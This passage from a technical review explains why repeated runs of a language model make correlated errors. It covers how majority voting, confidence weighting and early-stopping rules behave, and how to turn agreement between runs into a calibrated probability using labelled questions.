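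Wrong human labels raise the measured correlation because runs that judge the item correctly are all counted as errors, which makes the errors look shared. Zhang and Martinez found some debatable labels among the items on which the models disagreed most, but did not check the whole set. One of their prompts comes closer to open-ended reasoning because it withholds the reference answer, so the model has to solve the problem before judging the response. With this prompt, the correlation on the balanced items was still at least 0.50, although the output was a yes/no judgment.

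Mustahsan and colleagues, at the search company You.com, measured ρ on tasks where the model must find and state an answer. They ran each question 64 times and had another model mark each run right or wrong. On GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require several steps and tools such as web search, ρ ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 for GPT-4o and GPT-5 across three difficulty levels. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight model set-ups. At these values, ten runs are equivalent to about 1.3 to 2.7 independent ones, so the dependence also occurs outside yes/no judgments.

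The correlation between runs did not consistently rise or fall with a model's accuracy. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-5 was right more often than GPT-4o (44% against 7%), and its runs were more correlated (0.63 against 0.30). On FRAMES, GPT-5 was again more accurate, but its runs were less correlated (0.50 against 0.74 for GPT-4o with web search). Some of the variation between runs came from outside the model, because search results can change and runs that timed out counted as wrong.

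Their estimates of ρ also depend on the number of runs. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64. With only two runs, chance makes some questions look harder than others, and their formula counts this as real variation between questions. The variance ratio in the procedure above avoids this bias by accounting for chance variation, but an estimate from a few dozen questions will still be imprecise.

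Other tasks give very different values. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in a store of facts that an AI agent writes for itself, measured a correlation of only 0.077 over ten runs on each of 36 facts, so ten runs are worth about 5.9 independent runs. At the other extreme, *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each at temperature 0 and found almost no variation between repeats. Treating all 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5, roughly the square root of 30.

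A developer therefore has to measure ρ on the system's own task, and published evaluations rarely help. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, looked at nine public documents in which AI companies report safety tests. None described the dependence between responses well enough for a reader to interpret the results.

### Why separate runs fail on the same questions

Separate runs can be correlated simply because some questions are harder than others. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee worked this out in 1985 for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote decides between the outputs. Engineers hoped that the teams would make different mistakes, so that the majority would nearly always be right.

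In Eckhardt and Lee's model, θ is the probability that a newly written program fails on a particular input. The teams work separately, so on any one input their programs fail independently. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that two programs both fail is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

Independence would give only the first term. The second is positive unless every input is equally hard, so two programs fail together more often than their average failure rates suggest. The same equation applies to a language model if θ is the probability that a run gets a particular question wrong, and the correlation between runs is then

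$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}(\theta)}{E[\theta]\,(1-E[\theta])}$$

Suppose a model gets half its questions wrong 5% of the time and the other half wrong 45% of the time. It is wrong 25% of the time on average, so two independent runs would both be wrong on 6.25% of questions. In fact, two runs are both wrong on 10.25% of questions, so ρ is 0.04/0.1875 = 0.21.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether 27 programs, written separately from one specification, failed independently, running each through a million tests. The embedded-systems engineer Jack Ganssle quotes its conclusion that a model based on independence "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later reported that the programs were individually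 very reliable, but that more than one failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, that they had examined one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. A vote could still be more reliable than a single program, but their result shows that one cannot calculate its reliability by multiplying the individual failure rates. The result matters again because language models have made it cheap to generate many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Versions from one model will probably share more mistakes than Knight and Leveson's did, because theirs were written by 27 people with different educations.

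Dependence is hardest to measure in very reliable systems, because they rarely fail individually and even more rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence for life-critical software. A developer whose model makes two mistakes on 200 labelled questions has a milder version of this problem, because the estimate of ρ depends almost entirely on those two questions.

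Asking the model which questions are hard does not solve the problem either. In one of their prompts, Zhang and Martinez asked the models to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5. Accounting for these ratings removed between 0% and 35% of the variance beyond what independence predicts, and less than 15% for four of the six models they could compare. The models gave most items low ratings, and one rated all 250 at 1 or 2.

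### The effective number is not an exponent

If ten runs count as 1.73 independent ones, updating as if one had 1.73 independent pieces of evidence can overstate the probability that the answer is right. In the two-answer example, one run has a likelihood ratio of 2.85. Raising this to the power 1.73 gives odds of 6.1 to 1, or a probability of 0.86, whereas the exact probability is 0.80. Adding runs makes the error slightly worse, because this estimate rises towards 0.88 while the true probability never exceeds 0.80.

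The shortcut would be correct if each source reported a number instead of a yes or no, with normally distributed errors that all had the same variance and the same correlation with each other under both hypotheses. If N such sources all reported the same number, their combined likelihood ratio would be exactly that of one report raised to the power N_eff. The variances and correlations completely describe the dependence between normal errors of this kind. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds that with many equally correlated experts, the gain over a single expert approaches a factor of 1/ρ.

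With yes/no answers, accuracy and the correlation ρ do not determine how likely a shared answer is to be correct. The probability that ten runs all agree depends on the whole distribution of θ, the chance that a run answers a given question correctly, whereas ρ depends only on the mean and variance of θ. In the two-answer example, θ is either 0.1 or 0.9, and the probability that a shared answer is correct cannot exceed 0.80, however many runs agree. Suppose θ instead follows a beta distribution with the same mean and the same ρ of 0.53. An answer shared by ten runs is then correct with probability 0.88, and one shared by a thousand runs with probability 0.98, and the probability continues to approach 1 as more runs agree. A developer who knew only the accuracy and the correlation could not tell which of these cases applied.

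Kaur similarly warns that, in safety tests, putting an effective number into a formula for independent trials is only an approximation. An effective number is usually a fraction, such as 1.73, while a number of trials must be whole. She considers it sounder to model how the failure rate varies from prompt to prompt.

The ceiling of 1/ρ also does not limit the accuracy of a vote. In the example where the model is wrong 5% of the time on half the questions and 45% on the rest, no number of runs counts as more than 4.7 independent ones. But the model is right more than half the time on every question, so the majority of 1,001 runs would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The developer learns little more about the model's average accuracy from the extra runs, but can use them to identify its most probable answer to each question.

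### When correlated runs agree and are right

Runs also agree when a question is easy, so a high ρ alone is not a reason to distrust their agreement. Gemma-4-26B had a correlation of 0.88 and was right about 95% of the time, so its runs mostly agreed on correct answers. Gemma-3-1B had the same correlation but an accuracy of 55%, so its agreement deserved much less trust. With correlations this high, an answer that all ten runs share is not much more reliable than the model's first answer, and most of the confidence it deserves comes from the model's accuracy.

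Mustahsan and colleagues treat a correlation of 0.75 or more as good because they want a benchmark result to reflect the questions rather than the luck of one run. But a correlation that high also makes a vote less likely to correct the model's mistakes.

At lower correlations, agreement can be very informative if the model's mistakes come mostly from guessing rather than from a misconception. Suppose a model answers yes/no questions for which yes and no are equally likely to be correct. It is right 98% of the time on 60% of the questions and guesses on the other 40%. A single run is right 79% of the time and ρ is 0.33, so ten runs count as only 2.5 independent runs. But when all ten agree, which happens on about half the questions, their answer is right more than 99.9% of the time, because ten guesses almost never match. The shortcut of raising one run's likelihood ratio to the power 2.5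 is too cautious here, as it gives only 96%.

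## Choosing an answer by vote and deciding when to stop sampling

After sampling several runs, a system has to choose an answer and, as a separate task, state how confident it is. To choose, it only needs to know which candidate is most likely to be right. If one answer has a probability of 0.4 and six others have 0.1 each, the system should choose the first and report that this answer is more likely wrong than right. A vote can therefore be a good way to choose an answer even if the vote shares are poor estimates of probability.

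### When a vote finds the right answer

Suppose a model gives the right answer on 40% of its runs and each of six wrong answers on 10%. A single run is usually wrong, but a vote over 100 runs returns the right answer more than 99.99% of the time, because the right answer gets about 40 votes and each wrong answer gets about 10.

Now suppose the model still gives the right answer on 40% of its runs, but gives one particular wrong answer on 50% and other wrong answers on the remaining 10%. A vote over 100 runs is right only about one time in seven, and a vote over 1,000 runs is right less than one time in a thousand, so adding runs makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

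Voting helps when the right answer is more common than any single wrong answer. The accuracy of a single run doesn't determine this, since it is 40% in both cases.

Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* where the most common answer was wrong. In 99 runs on the question of who wrote *Intensity*, Stephen King got 47 votes and the right answer, Dean Koontz, got 42. The remaining ten runs gave various other answers.

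### Problems on which voting lowers accuracy

A benchmark contains questions of both kinds, so an average can hide a great deal of harm. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the effect of voting on each of the 198 problems in GPQA-Diamond, a four-option science test. It compared the expected accuracy of a 64-run vote with that of a single run, using 64 runs per problem from two small models that do not write long reasoning before they answer.

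| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Average accuracy of one run | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy of a 64-run vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most problems but slightly raised the average, because many small losses were outweighed by a few large gains. If the model gives the right answer on 5% of its runs, a vote will almost never return it, so voting lowers accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Voting raises accuracy by nearly 60 points when the right answer appears on 40% of runs and no wrong answer is as common. The largest gain for Qwen was 66 points and the largest loss was 47.

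The share of harmed problems is high in large part because the test is hard for these models. Voting lowers accuracy on practically every problem where a wrong answer is the most common one, unless the model never gives the right answer. Qwen's 64-run vote was wrong about 63% of the time, so voting was bound to reduce accuracy on many problems. Llama was barely better than the 25% expected from guessing. The share would be much smaller on an easier test. Bahuguna had fixed his predictions before analysing 151 of the problems, and the results on those problems confirmed them.

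A developer would like to know in advance which problems voting harms, so as not to vote on them. If someone who knew the answers had picked the best number of runs for each problem, accuracy would have reached 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat inflated because Bahuguna used the same runs to pick the number and to score the result. He estimates that perfect choices would raise accuracy over a single run by 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

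He then tried to get some of this gain without knowing the answers. One rule drew eight runs, returned their most common answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise voted over all 64. It saved about a third of the runs, but its accuracy, 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, was practically the same as always using 64. The rule had little chance of raising accuracy, because when six of eight runs agree, a 64-run vote will usually return the same answer. It also never returned the answer from a single run, which is the better choice on most of the harmed problems.

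The accuracy of the winning answer is better evidence. When at least 75% of Llama's runs agreed, the winning answer was right on 28.6% of problems, slightly less often than when fewer than half agreed. High agreement was somewhat informative for Qwen, whose winning answer was right on 52.5% of problems with that level of agreement.

Bahuguna also tested token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens and is low when the model appears confident. Average entropy predicted which problems voting would harm with an AUROC of only 0.63 for Qwen and 0.52 for Llama, where 0.5 is chance. The average covers the whole chain of thought, about 602 tokens for Qwen, and only one of those tokens is the answer, so it mostly reflects how predictable the prose is.

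### Confidence at the answer itself

To avoid this dilution, Bahuguna looked only at the token that states the answer and measured how much more probable the chosen option letter was than the next best one. For Qwen runs that disagreed with the majority answer across runs, the median odds in favour of the chosen letter were still at least 780 million to one. The preceding reasoning has probably settled the answer by the time the model writes the letter.

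The measure was slightly informative when Bahuguna compared runs across all the problems. The log odds exceeded 10 (odds above about 22,000 to one) for 82.0% of correct runs and 76.2% of incorrect ones. But voting means choosing between answers to the same problem. Within a problem, correct runs passed this threshold 1.4 percentage points less often than incorrect ones on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. A signal can therefore help a system tell easy questions from hard ones without helping it choose between answers to the same question.

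This analysis covers only one model, and Bahuguna did not build a voting rule around the measure. A workshop accepted the paper's first version, but he added these results afterwards, so no reviewer has checked them.

### What reasoning does to wrong answers

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Bahuguna tried to include three of them but could not get comparable results on his budget. One was unavailable through the service he used, and another used its whole token allowance on reasoning before giving an answer.

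Althoubi ran the comparison on models that anyone can download. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a setting that switches reasoning on and off without changing the weights, so any difference between the two modes can't come from model size or training data. He tested Qwen3 at two sizes (8 and 32 billion parameters) in both modes, plus four other models, running each setup eight times on each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. This gave 74,944 runs, half of them from Qwen3.

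To measure whether mistakes gather on one answer, he used a collision index, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong runs on the same problem give the same wrong answer. If n runs are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose five runs are wrong, with three answering 40 and two answering 45. Of the 20 ordered pairs of wrong runs, 6 + 2 = 8 match, so the index is 0.4. It would be 1 if all five gave the same answer and 0 if all five differed.

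Reasoning raised the average index in all ten comparisons (five benchmarks at two model sizes), by a median of 0.13. It also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the runs were right. Althoubi calls these problems the danger zone because a vote on them can go wrong. The table shows four of the ten comparisons. MATH-500 contains 500 mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro is a test with ten options per question.

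| Benchmark and model size | Collision index, reasoning off | Collision index, reasoning on | Problems at risk, reasoning off | Problems at risk, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.30 | 0.49 | 11.8% | 3.0% |
| AIME, 32B | 0.10 | 0.19 | 78.7% | 13.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond, 8B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 47.0% | 33.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 21.4% | 15.0% |

Averaged over all ten comparisons, the share at risk fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. That drop was clear in every comparison, but the rise in the collision index was less certain. Given the number of problems, chance could explain four of the ten increases individually. The main evidence for a rise is that the index increased in all ten comparisons, which would happen only about once in a thousand times if reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent. Each model contributes five comparisons, so they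 are not fully independent and the true probability is higher.

A simpler explanation would be that a reasoning model makes mistakes mainly on the hardest problems, where wrong answers coincide more often in any mode. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which the model made at least two mistakes in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.12.

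With reasoning, the model needs correcting by vote less often, but its remaining mistakes are harder to outvote. On MATH-500, moving from one run to eight removed about a quarter of the errors, both for the four sets of runs with reasoning and for the four without. When only a minority of runs were right, the vote still found the right answer 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without. The lower rate with reasoning is expected, but Althoubi had too few such problems to rule out chance.

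### Weighting runs by confidence

A plain vote counts every run equally. Many researchers have tried to improve on it by giving more weight to runs in which the model seems more confident. With m runs, final answers a_1 to a_m and weights w_1 to w_m, a weighted vote returns

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\,\mathbb{1}(a_i=a)$$

Equal weights give the plain vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues proposed a version called confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC) in 2025. Marina and colleagues implement it by having the model assess each of its answers, which yields a confidence score c_i from the probability it assigns to the answer being true. The scores then become weights:

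$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{c_j/T}}$$

The constant T controls how much confidence matters. Suppose one run answers 25 with confidence 0.9, and two runs answer 40 with confidence 0.6 each. At T = 1, the answer 40 wins because its two runs together have about 1.5 times the weight of the single run. At T = 0.2, the answer 25 wins because its one run has more than twice the combined weight of the other two. A very small T amounts to picking the most confident run, and a very large T amounts to a plain vote.

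Kang, Zhao and Song, in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, take confidence from the probabilities the model computes while writing. Their measure, self-certainty, is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens and low when it spreads it evenly, averaged over the whole run. They rank the N runs by self-certainty and give the run in position r a weight of

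$$v(r) = (N-r+1)^p$$

where a larger p gives more influence to the confident runs and p = 0 gives the plain vote.

In one of their examples, the task is to find the total price of 16 glasses that cost $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. The right answer is $64. Six runs, ordered from most to least confident, give 12.5, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50. The most confident run is wrong, and so is the plain vote, which returns 50. With p = 1, the runs have weights of 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, so 64 wins with a total weight of 9, against 6 each for 12.5 and 50.

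Such rescues were rare. With 64 runs from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH benchmark, the ranked vote with p = 1.2 was right on 64.1% of problems, against 63.4% for a plain vote. Setting p to 2 reduced accuracy to 60.0%, so a developer has to tune p on labelled questions. Picking the most confident run gave only 56.7%.

*Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2026) reports an even weaker result for self-certainty without a vote. With five runs of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on the 2025 AIME problems, choosing the most confident run scored 75.8%, choosing a run at random scored 76.3%, and a plain vote scored 85.4%.

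Savings in runs can be larger than gains in accuracy. Marina and colleagues report that CISC matches the accuracy of a plain vote with over 40% fewer runs on average. Their own method trains a small ranking model on labelled questions, using features such as how common an answer is and how similar the reasoning is across the runs that reached it. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, works and other entities, the ranker with 18 runs beat a plain vote over 99 runs. On MATH-500, it was only competitive with other methods.

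### A large test of weighted voting

Althoubi tested whether weighting votes by confidence improves on a plain vote. He tried six signals as weights, including log-probability, token entropy and the length of the run, and a seventh method that combined all six. He ran each method with eight models on five benchmarks, for 280 combinations in total. If weighting had no effect, we would expect about 14 of these to show a significant improvement by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Only five did, and none remained significant after he corrected for the number of tests.

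| Source | Models | Runs per question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 to 64 | Ranked vote right on 56.5% of questions on average over four benchmarks, plain vote on 56.2% |
| Komiyama and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | Most confident run right on 75.8%, plain vote on 85.4% |
| Marina and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Up to 99 | Trained ranker with 18 runs beats a 99-run plain vote on PopQA |
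| Althoubi | Eight open-weight models, 7B to 32B | 8 | No significant gain over a plain vote in 280 combinations |

These results conflict less than they seem to. In Althoubi's data, the weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and when the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. That is consistent with a real gain of a few tenths of a point, about what Kang and colleagues report. His benchmarks contain between 83 and 500 problems, and a gain of half a point on 500 problems is two or three extra correct answers, too few for such a test to detect. His result therefore makes a large and general improvement very unlikely for the signals he tested, but it doesn't prove that weighting is useless.

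He did not test self-certainty as a signal, and he did not try discarding runs. DeepConf, which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2025, filters out low-confidence runs and can stop one before it finishes. Dropping runs can change a vote more than reweighting them does, and it can also save tokens. His combined method learned its weights from MATH-500 and brought no gain on the other four benchmarks, so a trained ranker probably needs labelled questions similar to those it will be used on.

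Higher confidence can count against a run. When Althoubi fitted the combined method to Qwen3-8B, a higher probability at the answer token counted in favour of a run when reasoning was off, but against it when reasoning was on. The effect did not reverse for the 32-billion-parameter model, and these are single estimates without error ranges. Developers who use weights should therefore refit and retest them whenever the model or its reasoning setting changes.

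### Votes that exceed expectations

Confidence weights still favour a mistake if the model makes it confidently. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a different correction for crowds whose members share misleading information. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

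Suppose 60% of a group say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and 40% say it is not. Yes voters expect nearly everyone to agree. Many no voters know that the capital is Harrisburg but that Philadelphia is the obvious guess, so they too expect many yes votes. If the average prediction is 75% yes and 25% no, "no" has received more votes than predicted, so it wins, which is the correct result.

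The method works because people with the right answer know something the others don't, including why the others go wrong. Separate runs of one model may not meet this condition. A run that answers Dean Koontz and a run that answers Stephen King have the same weights and prompt, and differ only by chance in sampling. The method would pick Koontz only if the runs' average prediction for his share of the vote were below the 42% he actually received. If each run instead expected the others to agree with it, the average prediction would roughly match the actual shares, and the method would have no basis for choosing between the answers. A developer can check this by having each run answer labelled questions and predict the vote.

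### Stopping when the leader is clear

Most improvements to the vote are small, so a developer may gain more by reducing the number of runs. If the first several runs all agree, further runs will rarely change the result. An adaptive method checks the answers as they arrive and stops sampling when another answer is unlikely to overtake the leading one.

Adaptive-Consistency, which Aggarwal and colleagues introduced in 2023, decides when to stop sampling by comparing the two most common answers. Suppose the leader has v_1 votes and the runner-up has v_2, and let x be the leader's long-run share of the votes between the two. If every value of x was equally plausible before sampling, then x has a beta distribution with parameters v_1 + 1 and v_2 + 1 given these counts. The system stops when the probability that x exceeds one half passes a threshold.

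With a threshold of 0.95, three matching runs are not enough, because the probability is 0.938. A fourth raises it to 0.969, and the system stops. If one of the early runs disagrees, the leading answer needs six votes to one, which gives 0.965.

Early stopping changes what the agreement share means. If sampling stops after four matching runs, the agreement share is 1, but a model that gives an answer only 60% of the time will produce that answer four times in a row on 13% of attempts. A system that later uses the share as a measure of confidence should therefore record its stopping rule too.

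Komiyama and colleagues' rule takes all the answers into account, and allows for answers that have not yet appeared. For each question, the system repeats these steps:

1. Draw a run and add its answer to the counts.
2. Generate 1,000 answer distributions that are plausible given the counts, each reserving a little probability for unseen answers.
3. Find the fraction P of these distributions in which the current leader is the most probable answer.
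4. Compute the Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly the votes support the claim that the leader is the model's most probable answer. With s different answers so far, it is approximately

$$\text{BF} = s\,\frac{P}{1-P}$$

5. Stop if the Bayes factor reaches a chosen threshold or the number of runs reaches a limit, and return the leader. Otherwise draw another run.

On MATH-500, GPT-OSS-20B needed an average of three runs per question under this rule to match a fixed ten-run vote, and about ten to match a fixed 100-run vote. The rule saved a smaller share of tokens than of runs, because it stops early mainly on easy questions, which tend to have short answers.

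Checking the votes after every run makes it more likely that sampling will stop on a lucky lead. Even if two answers are equally probable, one will sometimes pull ahead by chance, and each check is another opportunity to stop at such a moment. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) presents a stopping rule that accounts for this. After each run, the rule tests whether the leading answer is reliably ahead of the runner-up, and also of all the remaining answers combined. Whenever it stops, the probability that the returned answer is not the model's most probable one is at most a chosen ε.

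They also estimate how many runs this takes. If the two most probable answers have probabilities p_1 and p_2, the rule needs on average about

$$N \approx \frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

The number of runs needed depends most on the gap between the two leading answers, because it is inversely proportional to the square of that gap. If a model gives one answer 40% of the time and every other answer 10%, it takes about 33 runs to identify the leading answer with an error probability of 5%. If the two leading answers have 50% and 40%, it takes about 540. If Stephen King's and Dean Koontz's shares in the 99 runs were the model's true probabilities, it would take about 2,100 runs to establish that King is ahead, so the 99 runs don't settle which of the two answers the model is more likely to give.

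### What the guarantees cover

All these guarantees concern the model's most probable answer, which may be wrong. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's rule, working as designed, will typically certify the wrong answer after about 540 runs. An ε of 0.05 therefore does not mean that the answer is 95% likely to be right.

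Komiyama and colleagues prove a similar result: as the threshold and the limit on runs increase, their rule returns the model's most probable answer with probability 1, provided no other answer is equally probable. For GPT-OSS-20B on the 2025 AIME, they estimate that an unlimited vote would be right on 90% of the problems. On the remaining 10%, the most probable answer is wrong, so no stopping rule can correct the result by drawing more runs.

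Cordero-Encinar and Duncan also study how to make the rule stop sooner by training the model further to prefer its own majority answers. This training needs no labelled questions and widens the gap between the leading answer and the runner-up. Suppose the two leading answers have probabilities of 50% and 40%, and training doubles the weight of the first relative to all the others. Their probabilities become about 67% and 27%, and the number of runs needed falls from about 540 to about 35. If the leading answer is wrong, the system reaches the same mistake much faster, and a single run is right less often than before the training.

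### Dividing a budget between questions

A system with many questions and a fixed total number of runs must divide the runs among the questions. *Optimal Self-Consistency for Efficient Reasoning with Large Language Models* uses voting theory and statistics to show that difficult questions should get more runs. Its method, Blend-ASC, sets the number of runs for each question during sampling. It works with any total number of runs and requires no tuning.

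The formula above shows why dividing runs equally between questions is wasteful. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and its next most common answer 5%, about eight runs are enough to identify the most common answer at a 5% error probability. Using 100 runs on that question and 100 on one with a 50–40 split would waste most of the first hundred and leave the second question unsettled.

Without labelled answers, a system can judge a question's difficulty only by how much the runs disagree. If the model almost always gives the same wrong answer to a question, that question looks as easy as one it almost always gets right, so it receives few runs. The extra runs go to questions where the vote is close, and they improve accuracy there only if the right answer is slightly ahead.

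## Turning agreement into a calibrated probability

The share of reasoning paths that agree on an answer is not the probability that the answer is right. The most direct way to estimate that probability is recalibration, which means checking on labelled questions how often the majority answer was right at each level of agreement.

### Fitting a map from agreement to accuracy

The procedure has five steps.

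1. Collect labelled questions of the kind the system will answer. Run each one exactly as the finished system will, with the same model, prompt, temperature and number of runs.
2. For each question, record the agreement share and whether the majority answer was right.
3. Set some questions aside and use the rest to fit a map, which is a function that takes an agreement share and returns a probability.
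4. Apply the map to the questions set aside and compute its ECE and Brier score. Compare them with the scores of a system that states the model's average accuracy every time.
5. Estimate how uncertain these scores are by resampling whole questions.

The simplest map for step 3 sorts the shares into bins and returns, for each share, the accuracy in its bin. If the majority answer was right on 45 of 60 questions with shares between 0.8 and 1, the map returns 0.75 for any share in that range.

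Isotonic regression chooses the bins automatically. It finds the step function that best fits the outcomes without ever falling as agreement rises. Suppose three groups of 20 questions each, in order of increasing agreement, have accuracies of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.55. Accuracy falls between the last two groups, so the method merges them and returns 0.60 for both.

Logistic scaling, also known as Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve with two parameters:

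$$\hat{p} = \sigma\big(a\,\text{logit}(s) + b\big), \qquad \text{logit}(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here s is the agreement share, a sets how steeply the probability rises with it, and b shifts the curve up or down. A share of 1 has an infinite logit, so the developer must first move it slightly below 1, for instance by using (k + 0.5)/(N + 1) when k of N runs agree.

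*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) points out that a simpler version, temperature scaling, has no b. Temperature scaling is unrelated to the sampling temperature. Without b, every share above 0.5 maps to a probability above 0.5. Those probabilities would have been far too high for Llama-3-8B in Bahuguna's test, where even answers with high agreement were usually wrong.

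Evidence on which calibration map works best is mixed. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which deals with confidence expressed in ordinary language, found Platt scaling consistently better than binning, isotonic regression and temperature scaling. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), isotonic regression cut the ECE of one of Llama-3.1-8B's confidence estimates by 90%, to 0.064 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.110), and Platt scaling cut it by 85%, to 0.091 (0.062 to 0.141). The intervals overlap, so this result doesn't settle which method is better. With few labelled questions, a two-parameter curve such as Platt scaling is probably safer because it has less freedom to fit noise.

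None of these maps makes agreement much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a strictly increasing map leaves AUROC unchanged, because it keeps the questions in the same order. If right and wrong answers get equal agreement, a good map gives them all the same probability.

### A worked example with two models

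Ding's audit provides figures for a two-bin map. In a graduate computer science course, 53 students collected 265,000 runs, 50 per question, on GPQA and AIME. Each student compared two set-ups on the same questions: gpt-4.1-nano against gpt-4.1-mini, gpt-4.1-mini with and without chain-of-thought prompts, or gpt-4.1-mini against gpt-4.1. The table shows two of the set-ups on GPQA. The accuracies in the bottom row follow from the top row and the overall accuracies of 48% and 58%.

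| Agreement share | gpt-4.1: fraction of cases | gpt-4.1: majority answer right | gpt-4.1-mini, chain of thought: fraction of cases | gpt-4.1-mini, chain of thought: majority answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 77% | 52% | 59% | 72% |
| Below 0.8 | 23% | 35% | 41% | 38% |

A system using gpt-4.1 should therefore state 0.52 when agreement is high and 0.35 when it is not. This would lower its Brier score from 0.42, when it states the raw share, to about 0.24. But always stating 0.48 would score 0.25, so nearly all the improvement comes from lowering the average stated confidence. For gpt-4.1-mini with chain of thought, the map scores about 0.22 and always stating 0.58 scores 0.24, so agreement contributes somewhat more. These scores make the maps look slightly better than they are because they were calculated on the same data used to build the maps.

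Ding also computed the rank correlation between the agreement share and whether the majority answer was right. This is 0 if the two are unrelated, and positive if right answers tend to have more agreement. Across twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, it ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, so agreement was always informative but never a strong guide. One likely reason for the difference between benchmarks is that wrong answers can scatter over a thousand integers on AIME but over only three options on GPQA.

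Some of the agreement on GPQA reflected the position of an option rather than its content. Ding gave 48 questions to gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1 in the original order and in two random orders, with 50 runs for each order. The content of the majority answer stayed the same in all three orders on only 35% of questions for gpt-4.1-mini and 56% for gpt-4.1. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained. A developer can reduce this problem by shuffling the options separately for each run, so that a preference for a position spreads votes across different answers.

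The students wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding later compared gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini on 48 questions, using recorded versions from April 2025. Both got 48% right, but gpt-4.1's average agreement share was higher (0.89 against 0.82), so its overconfidence did not depend on the students' set-up. Some GPQA questions also seem to have a wrong answer key, which makes confident answers look worse than they are. These models are old, and the main study includes none trained to reason at length, so a developer shouldn't use its percentages for a current model.

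### Why the map needs no estimate of the correlation

Recalibration doesn't multiply likelihood ratios, so it doesn't require independent runs. In the two-answer example, where the runs' basis is sound for 80% of questions, a developer with enough labelled questions would find that when all ten runs agree, their answer is right 80% of the time, so the map would return 0.80 even if the developer knew nothing about ρ or the shared basis.

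In the example where the model is right 98% of the time on most questions and guesses on the rest, the same procedure would return more than 0.999 for ten matching runs. The shortcut based on the effective number of runs gave an estimate that was too high in the first example and too low in the second. The labelled questions already reflect how dependence between runs affects both how often each agreement share occurs and how often it accompanies a right answer.

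The map from agreement to probability needs separate questions, because each question supplies only one outcome, however many runs it has. Suppose a bin contains 40 questions with 50 runs each, and the majority answer is right on 28 of them. The bin's accuracy is 70%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Treating the 2,000 runs as independent would wrongly shrink the margin to about 2 points. Actually reducing it to 5 points would take about 320 questions in the bin.

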